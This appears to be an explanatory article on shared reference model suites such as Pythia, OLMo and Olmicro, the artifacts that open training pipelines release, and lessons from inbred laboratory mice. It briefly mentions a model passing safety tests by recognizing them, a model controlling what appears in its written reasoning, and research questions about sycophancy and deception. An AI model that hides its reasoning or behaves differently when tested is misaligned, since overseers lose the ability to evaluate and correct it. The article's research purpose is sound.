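# Shared reference model suites for alignment research: which questions need open training pipelines, and what biology's shared strains teach

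## Background: how a language model is trained, and what shared strains are

A reference suite is a family of language models that one group trains by a single documented recipe and releases with the training data, the code and copies of the models saved partway through training. This lets researchers in different places study the same training runs. An ordinary "open weights" release includes the finished model's parameters but not the data or code. An "open pipeline" includes everything an outsider needs to follow the training and run it again.

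Suites of this kind raise two questions. The first is which questions in alignment research need an open pipeline and which a researcher can settle with finished weights. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to notice when they do not. The second is what a field gains and loses when many of its researchers study the same few objects. Biologists have done this for more than a century, especially with the inbred laboratory mouse, and other fields can learn from their experience.

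### From bulk text to an assistant

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights (also called parameters), and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions:

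P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probability to real text. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

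Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. A model derived from it through the later stages of training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

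Many developers now add a mid-training phase between pretraining and those later stages. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and define it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialized data such as code or mathematics with some of the general text. The task is still next-token prediction, but the new mix prepares the model for particular subjects. When Liu and colleagues made code 20 percent of the mix for a one-billion-parameter model, its loss on Python after later fine-tuning fell from 2.174 to 1.888, while its loss on a set of general instructions hardly changed.

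The content of the training stages can overlap. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training mix that deliberately includes instructions with answers and worked chains of reasoning. In a test run, these additions raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. In another trial, the team left in the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The model then produced the markers unprompted, which broke the automatic reading of its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 49 to zero. An assistant-like habit in a base model may therefore come from mid-training rather than from the web text used in pretraining, and checking this requires access to the mid-training data.

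Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining but is computed only on the answer, so the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. For example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with more quiz questions, while a model that has gone through SFT answers "Paris".

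The next step uses comparisons. Each item holds a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and an answer that the judge rejected. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict such judgments and then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For a prompt x, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, its loss is

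−log σ( β · [ log π(c|x)/π₀(c|x) − log π(r|x)/π₀(r|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before the step, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer has gained more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one has. Lambert describes the effect as mainly one of style and manner: warmth, length, formatting. He also notes an oddity. The formula rewards only the gap, and in practice the probability of both answers can fall, the rejected one further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

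*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the third step as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from its own text instead of imitating answers supplied to it. It learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail.

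Researchers disagree about how much these steps add, and the answer affects where to look for the origin of a behavior. Under the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and alignment teaches it only which format to use with users. Lambert thinks this is too strong. He prefers the view that post-training draws out what the base model can already do, but he doubts that even this milder view fits the newest recipes, which use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

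Ettinger and colleagues report in unusual detail how long each training stage took for the first release of Olmo 3 Think 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Their table includes a short extra phase that taught the model to handle long documents.

| Stage | What the team ran | Processors and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
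| Mid-training | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens | 512 GPUs each, about 1.5 days |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 GPUs, about 1 day |
| SFT | Four runs with different learning rates | 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, then 12 hours of evaluation and merging |
| DPO | A set of runs with different learning rates | 64 GPUs each, about 18 hours, spread over several days by faults |
| RLVR | Final reinforcement learning runs | About 5 days |

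The whole process took about 56 days and would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The post-training rows also show that a finished model is partly the product of selection, since the team ran SFT four times and chose among the results. The published weights contain no record of the rejected candidates.

### One run in detail

A hypothetical training run has 100,000 steps. In each step, the software draws a batch of text, say 4 million tokens, computes the model's loss on it, works out which small change to each weight would lower that loss, and makes those changes. A setting called the learning rate scales the changes. By the end, the model has been trained on 400 billion tokens.

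Every 1,000 steps, the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The run produces a hundred checkpoints, each a working model that researchers can test. If the checkpoint from step 41,000 cannot add two-digit numbers and the one from step 42,000 can, the ability appeared between those steps. Researchers could not learn this from the last checkpoint alone.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run still differs from the final model from a shorter run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss falls much faster during this decay than in the rest of training. The checkpoint from step 60,000 has not gone through this decay, so it will look worse than a model whose developer planned on 60,000 steps from the start.

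Weights alone are also not enough to continue a run faithfully. Common optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the slopes that show which way the loss falls) and one of the squares of those gradients. These averages are called the optimizer state. If the machines crash at step 60,400, the engineers can restart from the weights saved at step 60,000, but with the averages reset to zero, training will follow a somewhat different path. To resume the original path, they also need the optimizer state and the position in the data. Together with the weights, these make up a training state.

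This bookkeeping may affect results as well as repairs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* compared ordinary fine-tuning after pretraining with a schedule that introduced the specialized data before pretraining ended. The early schedule used the specialized data 2.8 to 9.9 times more efficiently, depending on the subject. According to the paper, this is probably because the early schedule doesn't reset the optimizer state or warm up the learning rate a second time.

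Data order is the sequence in which the model reads the batches. A single number, the seed, starts the random-number generator that sets the initial weights and shuffles the data. Anyone who has the data, the code and the seed can therefore work out which 4 billion tokens the model read between steps 41,000 and 42,000. The same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice on their 32-billion-parameter model, using different seeds, and then averaged the weights. On mathematics, the averaged model scored 2.9 points higher than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points.

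In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used all these pieces to repeat the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model. The stage has 23,852 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, and Ai2 had released three versions of it, each trained with a different seed. Banaei and colleagues loaded the checkpoint from just before the stage, with its optimizer state, and rebuilt the data order from one of the seeds. They then trained the model again, replacing selected pieces of text with their own documents and leaving everything else in its original place. A run that repeats another with one deliberate change is called a counterfactual run.

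### What alignment researchers look for

Three behaviors recur in the work that uses such runs. One is sycophancy, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave an early definition as the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Others use a broader definition. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, include flattery and affirmation in general, so they count a model that soothes someone who has behaved badly as well as one that drops a correct answer when the user objects. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word ordinarily means insincere fawning to gain favor, which presumes a motive. Applied to a language model, it describes a pattern in the answers without assuming a motive. Batzner and colleagues add that the studies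 that measure this pattern do not ask people whether they perceive the answers as sycophantic.

A model deceives someone when its output leads them to a false belief and so serves an end other than informing them, even though the model can give the accurate answer in other circumstances. That ability separates deception from error. It also makes deception hard to establish, because a researcher has to show what the model could have said as well as what it said.

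Memorization is the lasting effect of a particular text on a model that has trained on it. In the clearest cases, the model can recite the text. In weaker cases, it only assigns the text a slightly higher probability than it would have without training on it. That baseline is hard to know, because a well-written or conventional page is already probable. Banaei and colleagues therefore measure memorization as the difference between two training runs, one that included the document and one that did not.

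### The inbred mouse

At the start of the twentieth century, researchers bought their mice from hobbyists. Telford's essay *The Mouse as a Microscope* describes Abbie Lathrop's farm in Granby, Massachusetts, which bred mice for collectors and later also supplied Harvard's geneticists. Variation among the mice was a serious problem for cancer research. A tumor transplanted from one mouse grew in some recipients and failed in others, and researchers could not predict which.

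C. C. Little, then a student at Harvard, suspected that differences in the animals' genes were to blame, and in 1909 he began to breed those differences out. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen had already done this with beans, fertilizing plants with their own pollen for generation after generation until each line was genetically uniform. He then found that planting the largest seeds from a line no longer made the next crop's seeds larger. With no genetic variation left, only the environment could account for differences in size. Genetically uniform mice are useful for the same reason. If two mice have the same genes and only one receives a drug, their genes cannot explain why they fare differently.

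Mice cannot fertilize themselves, so breeders create inbred strains by mating brothers with sisters. By convention, a strain counts as inbred after twenty generations, when an animal has two matching copies of more than 98 percent of the genes that varied at the outset. Little's teacher, William Castle, expected such animals to sicken and thought a perfectly pure line was as imaginary as a mathematician's perfect circle. Many of Little's lines did fail, but a silvery-brown strain named DBA survived and accepted transplanted tumors far more predictably. Little later produced C57BL/6, or "black 6", now the most widely used laboratory mouse in the world.

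Black 6 is a shared strain, a genetically defined line of a laboratory organism that many laboratories use. Within a single experiment, a smaller group can reveal an effect when the animals vary less. Uniformity helps even more between experiments because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains, a second laboratory can repeat or extend the work of the first on closely similar animals. Little, who wanted biology to have something like the chemist's standard reagents, told the US Congress that his laboratory could produce "as nearly a chemically pure animal" as was possible and had shipped more than 65,000 in a year.

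That laboratory was the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which Little and seven colleagues founded in 1929. It gave its mice away until it lost its patrons' funding in the Depression, then sold them for ten cents each. Today it maintains about 13,000 strains. It is a stock center, an institution that keeps, authenticates and distributes strains or cell cultures. Strains need stock centers because mutations accumulate in every colony, so two laboratories that breed the same strain separately will eventually have genetically different mice. Copies of a checkpoint do not diverge in this way, because the file can be copied exactly.

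Uniformity also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that highly standardized organisms can be less representative of what biologists want to learn about, and that some researchers now put back variation that their predecessors worked to remove. Extending a result from black 6 mice to other mice, let alone to people, requires separate evidence. The same is true of extending a result from one family of language models to others.

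## What makes a set of models a reference suite

A release of language models works as a reference suite when it meets five conditions. The models come in several sizes trained with the same recipe. The training data is public, and outsiders can work out its order in each model's training run. The developer saved checkpoints often enough to show when a change happened. The developer also released the training states others need to resume a run, and documentation that explains how all the files relate to each other.

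In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set out most of these requirements after finding that no existing family of models met them. They asked for public models trained on public data, checkpoints that researchers can link to the exact text used in training up to that point, and a consistent design across sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. They did not ask for resumable states, but some later suites include them.

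### What goes missing without each condition

If a 12-billion-parameter model flatters its users more than a 1-billion-parameter model from the same developer, researchers can attribute the gap to size only if both models were built the same way. In many model families, they weren't. Park (2026) notes in *Olmicro*, a Korean summary of the technical report on a recent suite, that the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models learned from larger "teacher" models, so a comparison across sizes also picks up the teacher's influence. To keep their models comparable across sizes, Biderman and colleagues trained the smaller ones with batches four to eight times the usual size and gave every model a layer layout that developers normally avoid below 6 billion parameters. To their surprise, the models performed about as well as others of their size.

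Public training data is of limited use unless researchers know the order in which the models trained on it. The Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, holds 334 billion tokens by Pythia's tokenizer, but the models trained on only about 300 billion. A researcher who finds a passage in the Pile therefore cannot assume that a Pythia model trained on it. Biderman and colleagues provide a script that rebuilds every training batch, and they urge anyone who counts words or documents to use it.

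The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a researcher can date a change. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models pick up social stereotypes early in training. The main run of OLMo 2 1B had only six checkpoints before step 30,000, so the study also used Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, an additional run from the same initial weights with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000.

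Outsiders can watch a training run without its training states, but they need those states to change its course faithfully. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its models learn to restore text from random noise, and during most of training the noise covers the whole passage. The finished models made poor use of a clean prompt, and neither more parameters nor more training helped. Oba and colleagues suspected that this was because the models had never trained on a partly clean passage. To test this, they split each run into two branches after 1.9 trillion tokens. One branch continued unchanged for 100 billion tokens, while the other trained on the same text with the openings of some passages left clean. At all four model sizes, only the second branch learned to use a prompt. Because the branches shared everything up to the split, the change in the noise accounts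 for the difference.

Documentation matters most when someone else tries to repeat the work. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated Olmo 3 7B's pretraining and mid-training from scratch, using Google's software and chips. Their model matched the original on data that neither had trained on. They chose Olmo 3 partly because Ai2 had published its configurations, logs and evaluations as well as its data and code.

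Errors in checkpoint files or their labels can be mistaken for findings. Yahia and colleagues found that the finished base model of OLMo 2 13B was identical to two other files, one labeled as step 223,000 of pretraining and the other as step 4,000 of a mid-training run. At least one label is wrong, because a finished model cannot also be a copy from partway through its own pretraining. Three early checkpoints of the same model performed as if untrained, although the checkpoints just before and after them did not. Yahia and colleagues left those three out of their plots, but a less careful reader might have reported that the model repeatedly lost its abilities and regained them.

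### Openness and design

Openness is how much of the training process a developer publishes. A release falls between open weights and an open pipeline if the developer publishes the post-training data, code and stages but builds on a base model whose pretraining remains private. A reference suite needs an open pipeline, and its models must also differ from one another in a planned way.

Several fully open releases lack such a design, or have a different one. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is a single 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, so researchers cannot use it to isolate the effect of size. Comma, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, also comes in one size, 7 billion parameters. LLM360, a 2023 project, released two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal, with intermediate checkpoints. Amber was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal on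 a mix with much more code. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used the pair to study the effect of data, which researchers cannot do with a suite that uses one data mix for all sizes.

Other collections deliberately keep model size fixed, which complements suites that vary it. Yahia and colleagues used DataDecide, which includes 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different data recipes, and PolyPythias, which repeats Pythia's training with different seeds.

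Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative, publishes its data, code and weights, and Ettinger and colleagues class it as fully open, along with Stanford's Marin. But according to Park, the smallest model in each family has at least 7 billion parameters, which makes pretraining experiments expensive.

A benchmark is also shared, but it is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers can apply to any model. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, describe models that achieved top scores at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often by picking up signs of the hospital, such as medical devices in the image. The benchmark measured how often the models were right but did not show why. With a suite, researchers can look for the reason in the training data, then test their explanation by changing the data and training again.

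### Pythia

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia in 2023 as a set of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. The copy holds only 207 billion tokens, so training on it took about one and a half passes.

Every Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: the initial weights, ten copies at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one copy every 1,000 steps until training ends at step 143,000. GPT-Neo, an earlier family, offered at least 30 checkpoints per model, while BLOOM offered 8 and OPT offered 2. All Pythia sizes use the same batch size and data order, so by step 50,000, for example, the smallest and largest models had been trained on exactly the same data.

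Biderman and colleagues included three studies to demonstrate the suite. For a study of gender bias, they repeated the last 7 percent and the last 21 percent of training after changing most of the pronouns in the text from masculine to feminine. The retrained models showed less bias on a benchmark chosen for the purpose. These counterfactual runs required the data and the training code.

Biderman and colleagues used the data order to test whether a passage's place in the training run affects the chance that the model memorizes it, and found that it does not. Memorized passages turned up through training much like random events occurring at a steady average rate (a Poisson process).

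The remaining study compared models of different sizes at different checkpoints. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appear in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45 percent of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. Testing only the finished 12-billion-parameter model would have revealed the correlation, but not how late it appears.

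Pythia's age now limits its use. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, even the largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Park adds that it solves fewer than 5 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Pythia also stops after pretraining, so researchers can't use it to trace an assistant's behavior back through the stages of training.

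### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

OLMo 2 extends the record to post-training. It has versions with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page gives up to 5 trillion training tokens for the 7B and 13B models and up to 6 trillion for the 32B, roughly 17 and 20 times as many as Pythia was trained on. Ai2 also released separate models from the steps of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how assistants respond to different varieties of a language, lists the sequence for OLMo 2 1B as base model, SFT, DPO, a first round of RLVR and the final assistant. If a habit first appears after DPO, the preference data is the obvious thing to check.

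Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, but more branches. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL Zero models are made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The 7-billion-parameter versions of all three were trained from the same base model. If one shows a behavior that the others lack, the difference must have arisen after the split, even if the behavior builds on something the base model had already learned.

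Ettinger and colleagues call the complete record of every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency the "model flow". They have used it themselves. After the first release, they resumed the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. But Olmo 3 is limited as a suite for studying the effects of model size, because two sizes less than a factor of five apart can show a difference but not the shape of a trend.

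### Olmicro

Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30, 2026, to bring Pythia's approach to a newer generation of models. Its five models have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each went through pretraining, 100 billion tokens of mid-training and another 100 billion tokens to extend its context length to about 64,000 tokens. Together they provide 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. Ai2's *Olmicro* download page also offers the full training states.

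Olmicro's architecture differs from Pythia's. Pythia uses standard transformer layers, which have direct access to every earlier token but need more memory as the text grows. In Olmicro, only one layer in five works this way, and the rest keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text. Researchers who found a mechanism in Pythia will therefore have to check whether Olmicro has it too.

The two suites also differ in how much text they use to train each model. Pythia uses the same amount for every size, while Olmicro's pretraining uses about 2,000 tokens per parameter (not counting parameters that only encode the vocabulary), which comes to 423 billion tokens for the smallest model and 5.07 trillion for the largest. This suits research on forecasting. Ai2 reports that a trend line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points.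 Olmicro is less suited to research on size alone, because its finished models differ in both size and amount of training text. Comparing checkpoints taken after the same amount of text does not fully solve the problem. At 423 billion tokens, the smallest model has finished pretraining and its learning rate has fallen to zero, while the largest is only a twelfth of the way through.

Ai2 tried post-training Olmicro and reports that even the smallest models improved at mathematical reasoning. But Park notes that the release includes neither the post-trained models nor the code that produced them, so anyone who wants to study an Olmicro assistant has to post-train one themselves.

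### SwaFlow

SwaFlow comes from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Its main models, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, are the noise-restoring kind described above. For the three smaller sizes, Oba and colleagues also trained a "twin", an ordinary next-token predictor, on the same data in the same order. Comparing each model with its twin shows which results depend on the training task.

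SwaFlow's learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up, so an intermediate checkpoint is the same model that a shorter run would have produced. This is not true of Pythia or Olmicro. The constant rate makes the final model weaker, though Oba and colleagues recovered part of the loss by averaging the weights of many checkpoints. They also warn that they have not evaluated any of the models for safety, and the noise-restoring models still score close to chance on multiple-choice tests. The suite is therefore better suited to studying training than to studying an assistant's conduct.

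| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 | Olmicro | SwaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 8, from 70M to 12B, in two versions | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 7B, 32B | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | 150M, 500M, 1B, 3B; twins up to 1B |
| Training tokens | 300B each | Up to 5T (7B, 13B) and 6T (32B) | 5.5T in pretraining (32B) | 623B to 5.27T | 2T; 4T for the final 3B model |
| Checkpoints | 154 per model | Thousands in all | From every stage | 1,707 in all | 386 in all |
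| Data | Public; same order at every size | Public | Public | Public | Public; same order at every size |
| Optimizer state | Not among the 2023 conditions | Available for the 1B model | Carried over between the base model's stages | Released; reset at each stage | Released |
| Released post-training | None | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR, plus RL Zero | None | SFT of the final model |

### Cases that fit the definition poorly

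Tülu 3 falls short of a reference suite because only its post-training pipeline is open. The recipe is thoroughly documented, and the 8-billion-parameter version comes with separate SFT, DPO and final models, so a researcher can find out whether DPO made the model more sycophantic than it was after SFT. But the base model is Llama 3.1, which has open weights but was trained on text that Meta has not disclosed. If the base model was already sycophantic, researchers outside Meta can't check its training text for the cause.

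Pythia fails on a strict reading too, since Biderman and colleagues did not make optimizer states a condition. Whether an experiment needs them depends on where it begins. Olmicro's developers start each stage with the previous stage's weights and a fresh optimizer, so someone trying a new mid-training mix needs only the weights to follow the original procedure. Someone changing a single batch in the middle of pretraining also needs the optimizer state, because resetting it would disturb the comparison. Even SwaFlow's full training states omit the random-number generator, so a resumed run draws different noise from the original. Since Pythia largely created the category, it seems more useful to report where a suite's runs can resume and how closely they match the originals than to exclude Pythia.

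OLMo 2 7B and 13B raise a harder problem because their published base models are averages of several models. Late in training, Ai2 ran mid-training several times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. Researchers can follow each branch to its last step, but no branch ends at the published model. If a behavior appears early in one branch and late in another, there is no single point in training at which the final model acquired it.

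Yahia and colleagues dealt with this by choosing one branch to stand for the rest, the third for the 7B model and the fourth for the 13B. That is reasonable for behavior that settles during pretraining, before the branches separate, but riskier for anything that varies among them, as mathematics scores did between the two mid-training runs of Olmo 3 32B. A counterfactual run also takes more compute, because the researcher has to repeat every branch with the change and average them again. The branches are still useful, since they show how much data order can alter a model.

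The 1B model has no such merge, because Ai2 chose the third of its branches. Yahia and colleagues still found that the published base model differs from that branch's last checkpoint, and they suspect that the mismatch affects the comparison between the end of mid-training and the start of post-training. SwaFlow's final model has a milder version of this problem. Oba and colleagues averaged states saved every 20 billion tokens but released most of them only every 40 billion, so outsiders can only approximate the average.

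A suite can still include the merged models if the developer publishes the branches and the rule for combining them. Researchers then have a family tree of models, and they need an accurate record of it.

### Trained models as specimens

Biecek and colleagues want such records for trained models in general. They propose a discipline called Model Science, which would use datasets as probes to study trained models the way biologists study organisms. It would rely on shared catalogs of datasets, models and findings. The catalog of models would record, in machine-readable form, which model descends from which. If someone found a bias or an internal mechanism in one model, people working on its descendants could check for it. Each finding would refer to a specific version of a model.

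Biecek and colleagues argue that such findings are currently scattered across papers, blog posts and internal documents. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models but treats them as isolated items. They point to agriculture, where seed banks, standardized field trials and open data exchange allowed knowledge to accumulate. They also cite an example from neuroscience. Brenda Milner's decades of work with one patient, known as H.M., revealed the role of the hippocampus in memory, which averages over many patients would have hidden. They accept that a single case yields hypotheses and that group studies must test how widely these hold.

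Biecek and colleagues consider several objections. One is that interpretability, auditing and safety testing already have their own methods and conferences, and that merging them too early would dilute their expertise. They reply that they want shared vocabulary and records, not a single method. Another objection is that enough testing could show a model to be safe without anyone understanding how it works. They answer that testers can cover only the situations they foresee, and that a model might pass because it has learned to recognize tests. That reply supports studying models closely, but it does not settle whether studying the finished model is enough.

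Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process shaped by data, objectives, architecture and optimization. They want a science that can predict behavior from early signs in training and step in when a run goes wrong. Biecek and colleagues also aim to link training to behavior, so the two proposals are compatible. But a catalog that held only finished weights would serve Biecek and colleagues' proposal much better than Biderman, Khan and colleagues'. It could record that two related models share a bias, but it would lack the checkpoints and data needed to study how the bias arose.

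Tracing what a model was built from is laborious even when developers publish reports. *Model Maps* (2026) used technical reports from 2023 to 2025 to trace 15 model families from 13 organizations by hand, looking for the datasets, models and organizations they share as ancestors. Shared ancestry affects how much a repeated result tells us, because a behavior that appears in two families may have a single origin if both learned from the same teacher model or collection of text.

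## When a research question requires an open pipeline

Answering a research question requires an artifact, such as a checkpoint or a dataset, if researchers without it couldn't distinguish between two training histories that have different answers. By this test, some alignment questions need an open pipeline, but many need much less.

### Two histories that end in the same model

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, that starts at 0. Each training example is a number x, and each step moves the weight halfway towards it:

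w ← w + ½(x − w)

Run A trains on 4 and then on 2. The first example moves the weight from 0 to 2, and the second leaves it there. Run B trains on 0 and then on 4, so its weight stays at 0 and then moves to 2. Both runs end with the same model, so no test of that model can show which run produced it.

This makes no difference to questions about the finished weight alone, which is 2 after either run. But a researcher who asks whether the weight had already reached 2 halfway through training needs a copy saved after the first step to tell the runs apart, because the answer is yes for run A and no for run B.

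Another researcher might ask whether the training data included a 0. In this toy case, the researcher could work out the data from checkpoints saved at every step, because the size of each update depends on the example. But real suites save a checkpoint only every thousand steps or so. If both steps fall between two checkpoints, the checkpoints from the two runs also match, and the researcher needs the data itself to answer the question.

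A third researcher might ask what would have happened if the last example had been 0. Run A would have ended at 1 and run B at 0. To work this out, the researcher needs the weight just before the last step, the new example and the update rule. For a real model, they also need the optimizer state, which can differ between two runs even when their weights match.

To put the test in general form, let Q(h) be the answer to a question for training history h, and let R(h) be everything the developer released from that history. The release settles the question if, for any two plausible histories h and h′,

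R(h) = R(h′) implies Q(h) = Q(h′)

The question requires an artifact when this holds with the artifact in the release and fails without it.

The test would be too strict without the word "plausible". A model that recites a long, unusual poem could conceivably have produced it by chance, but this is so unlikely that the finished weights are enough to show the poem was in the training data. Two real runs also almost never end in exactly the same weights, and the differences may contain traces of their histories. In practice, whether a question needs an open pipeline therefore depends on whether any known method can detect those traces. Banaei and colleagues reran OLMo 2's mid-training and found that training on a document once usually leaves too faint a trace to identify. Better methods could shorten the list of required artifacts.

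A developer's own measurements can sometimes replace an artifact. If Ai2 published a sycophancy score for every checkpoint, outsiders could see when sycophancy rose without having the checkpoints. But they couldn't apply a measure invented later. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. This went unnoticed at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Researchers could test the finished model once the benchmark appeared, but Google has not released Gemini's intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders cannot find out when in training this control arose.

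### Four kinds of question

Behavior questions are about the finished model, for example whether it gives in when a user objects or which internal mechanism produces its flattery. Researchers can answer them with the weights alone, because the answer is the same for any training history that produces those weights. Those who study only the model's replies do not need the weights, just a way to send it prompts.

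To find out when a behavior appeared during training, researchers need intermediate checkpoints, spaced closely enough for the precision they want, because the finished weights could be the same whether it appeared early or late. Researchers don't need the training data, since they only have to run the same test on each checkpoint.

Origin questions are about which data or which stage of training produced a behavior. Researchers can test checkpoints from the boundaries between stages to see when the behavior rose, and search the data to see what the model was learning from at the time. Yang and colleagues did both to study sycophancy. They tested three model families after each major stage, then searched the training data using a "direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. They derived this direction from the finished models, using pairs of texts that differed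 only in the last token, which either agreed with the user's opinion or did not. They then ran each stage's data through the model to see how strongly it activated the direction. They note that both parts of the study required more than the final weights. They could not search Tülu 3's pretraining text because it is undisclosed.

They also describe a strong match between data and direction as suggestive, not as proof of cause. A dataset may activate the direction strongly and still have had little effect, perhaps because the model had already learned the behavior. To measure the effect, the researcher has to return to the point just before the developer introduced the dataset and train again without it. This requires the training state from that point, the code and the rest of the data in its original order. If a stage starts there with a fresh optimizer, the weights can replace the full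 training state.

The table applies the test to eight questions.

| Question | Kind | Least access | Histories that would otherwise look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant drop a correct answer when the user objects? | Behavior | A way to prompt the finished model | One ends in a model that gives in, the other in one that does not |
| What happens inside the model when it flatters? | Behavior | Finished weights | Both models give the same replies but compute them differently |
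| Did a stereotype appear early or late in pretraining? | Timing | Pretraining checkpoints | An early rise and a late rise to the same level |
| Could the model recognize a test before post-training? | Timing | The last checkpoint before post-training | One base model could, the other learned it later |
| Did the model train on a passage that it only partly remembers? | Origin | Searchable data, with the portion used in training | One model read the passage, the other read many similar ones |
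| Did DPO make the assistant more sycophantic? | Origin | Checkpoints from before and after DPO | Sycophancy rose during SFT in one run and during DPO in the other |
| Would different SFT data have produced a less flattering assistant? | Counterfactual | Weights from before SFT, the SFT data in order, the code | The habit came from the SFT data in one run and from pretraining in the other |
| Would the model deceive less if it had never read stories about deceptive AI? | Counterfactual | A training state from before the first such story, all later data in order, the code for every stage | One model learned deception from the stories, the other from something else |

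Only the last question needs nearly everything in an open pipeline. The two before it need the weights from one or two stage boundaries, and the SFT question also needs the SFT data and code. A developer can release enough to answer both without disclosing its pretraining text.

### Finished weights plus fine-tuning

The argument for open suites has three premises. Alignment researchers need answers about timing, origins and counterfactuals that they cannot get from finished weights. A shared pipeline serves them better than separate training runs by each team. And findings from open models apply, at least in part, to the models companies deploy.

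A critic of the first premise can point out that users only deal with the finished model. If it flatters them, its developer can measure the flattery and train it away, wherever it came from. Finished weights also allow proper experiments. Biecek and colleagues compare interpretability research to neuroscience. Neuroscientists learned what a brain region does by observing which abilities people lost when it was damaged, and researchers can likewise disable one component of a model and see what changes. Research on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, identified "induction heads", components that recognize a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. Biecek and colleagues argue that this discovery is still relevant to understanding GPT-4, unlike the benchmarks GPT-2 mastered.

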